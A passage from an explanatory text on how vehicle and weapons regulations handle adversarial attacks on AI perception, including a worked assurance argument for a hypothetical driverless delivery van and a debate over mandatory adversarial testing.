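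A companion text covers countries such as the US that do not approve vehicles before sale. Each country decides how to use it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, predicts that the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters include safety cases and testing methods, but none has security in its title.

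Both UN texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft that Sidley analysed required the vehicle to detect and respond to objects relevant to driving, but it set no numerical performance limits and required no particular technology, so a maker could comply with one kind of sensor or several. Connected Automated Driving also reports a principle that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Such a driver recognises a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a maker would find it hard to justify a car that did not.

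Reporting guidance could affect how much anyone learns about such attacks. One proposal would replace the reporting category "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is a control computer) with "Any cybersecurity threat identified" to such a computer (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Makers could leave out a sticker attack under the older wording because a sticker doesn't compromise a computer. The newer wording would make that omission harder to justify, though it still refers to computers rather than to what the cameras record.

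### What the Pentagon's directive requires

US weapons policy addresses adaptation by attackers more directly than any of these vehicle rules. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For a camera-guided drone, those countermeasures would include jamming, decoys and new paint designs on trucks. If the enemy can repaint its trucks in a week, testing only against the previous year's designs would not meet this requirement.

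The directive classifies weapons by which decisions a person makes. A drone that follows a truck an operator has selected is normally semi-autonomous, while one that chooses its own target is autonomous and generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The testing requirement covers both kinds and any later changes to them, so developers who retrain a detector have to check that the update has not weakened its safety features.

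Like the vehicle rules, the directive sets no minimum success rate. It leaves testers to decide which countermeasures are realistic and how many rounds of adaptation to allow. The wording above comes from the January 2023 version, which replaced the 2012 original. The department can reissue its directives at any time, so a contractor should check the department's official list before relying on this one.

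### An assurance argument for a delivery van

Suppose a company wants to run driverless delivery vans, each with cameras, a LiDAR and a radar, at up to 25 km/h in one district. At 25 km/h, a van needs about 7 metres to stop, assuming the same braking and reaction time used earlier for a car at 60 km/h. The company and all its results are invented.

The company claims that a van will stop before hitting a person in its path, even if someone has placed printed patterns or specially shaped objects in the street. The claim assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the perception software, has a stolen van to practise on and can spend several weeks revising a design. It does not cover lasers, radio transmitters or break-ins, and the company must make a separate argument about each before launch. It also does not cover people who only want to stop the van.

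| Test | Result | Use in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings | Objects optimised against all three sensors hid a person in 4% of scenes | Reveals a shared weakness, so the company adds a process that brakes for anything solid |
| Simulation | The van then stopped in 1,990 of 2,000 drives; all ten failures involved dark cloth that returned few laser pulses | Identifies a remaining weakness to test physically |
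| Closed track at 25 km/h | No collisions in 50 runs with each of six objects, including the cloth | Shows that these objects do not work reliably on the real van |
| Independent team, 40 days with full access | No collisions, but several designs made the van stop | Shows that skilled attackers found no easy method, and that the company needs a plan for stopped vans |
| 100,000 km of ordinary driving | One needless hard stop every 2,000 km | Shows how often the new process brakes for no reason |

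This evidence still leaves considerable doubt. Fifty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 5.8% for each object. If attackers made ten serious attempts a year with one of these objects, the chance of at least one collision could be as high as 45%. About 300 collision-free runs per object would lower the upper limit on that chance to about 10%, but more runs would still not cover objects that nobody has thought of.

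The company could reasonably start with a few vans at 15 km/h, where a collision has about a third of the energy of one at 25 km/h, while continuing the track tests. The results do not justify running the whole fleet at full speed.

The company also has to decide in advance which events would reopen the decision. These would include the publication of a working attack on the same LiDAR or detector, a change to the perception model, and a van failing to brake for a person when the recorded data do not explain why. After any of these, the vans would slow to 15 km/h until the company had repeated the relevant tests. The theft of a van would not reopen it, because the company already assumes in its argument that the attacker has one.

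A weaker argument for the same van might be that it is robust to attack because it carries three kinds of sensor and its detector scores 71 on nuScenes-C. The score measures how well the detector handles faults that no attacker chose, and the number of sensors does not show whether each one can make the van brake on its own. Even if both facts are true, a single object might still hide a person from all three sensors.

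The argument also lacks a specified attacker or harmful event, so no test result could contradict it. Even if a piece of cardboard caused this van to hit a dummy, the van would still have three kinds of sensor and a score of 71.

### Whether to require adversarial tests

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends regular security assessments of AI components throughout their life, covering threats that include adversarial inputs. Jin and colleagues also want stricter electromagnetic tests for LiDARs. Not everyone agrees that a maker should spend this much effort on deliberate attacks.

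Other researchers think the danger to road vehicles has been overstated. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported that altered stop signs fooled detectors only from some distances and angles. Later attacks that worked over a range of views have weakened their argument. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a more lasting argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, that most papers on defenses studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway because the wind also knocks them over.

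The record so far mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. The robotaxi attackers in Denver and Los Angeles did not try to deceive any sensor, and the death in Tempe and the dragging of a pedestrian in San Francisco both followed ordinary failures.

But the number of attacks can change much faster than the number of ordinary failures. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres a year and ordinary perception errors cause one injury crash every 2 million kilometres, or five a year. If attackers make 10 attempts a year and 5% cause an injury crash, attacks add 0.5 a year, and the company should spend most of its effort on ordinary errors. If someone then publishes an easy method and attempts rise to 200 a year, the same vans will have 10 injury crashes a year from attacks and still five from ordinary errors.

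A low count of attacks is also less reassuring if nobody could have recognised one. A car that misses a sign patterned by an attacker leaves much the same record as one that misses a dirty sign, unless it has stored the camera images. Regulation 155 requires makers to record data that help investigators analyse attacks, but it does not specify raw sensor data. GlobalAutoRegs reports a related concern from Japan that investigators may be unable to trace the cause of a crash when one AI model does the whole driving task.

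A regulator could require adversarial tests before deployment but scale them to the attackers a vehicle is likely to meet. Testing the delivery van with printed patterns and placed objects costs little compared with a collision, and several of these tests also reveal ordinary weaknesses, such as the weak laser return from dark clothing. Tests with a tracking laser are harder to justify for a slow van in a quiet district than for a fleet of robotaxis on fast roads. A military drone is already being jammed by the enemy, so the case for waiting until attacks become common doesn't apply to it.
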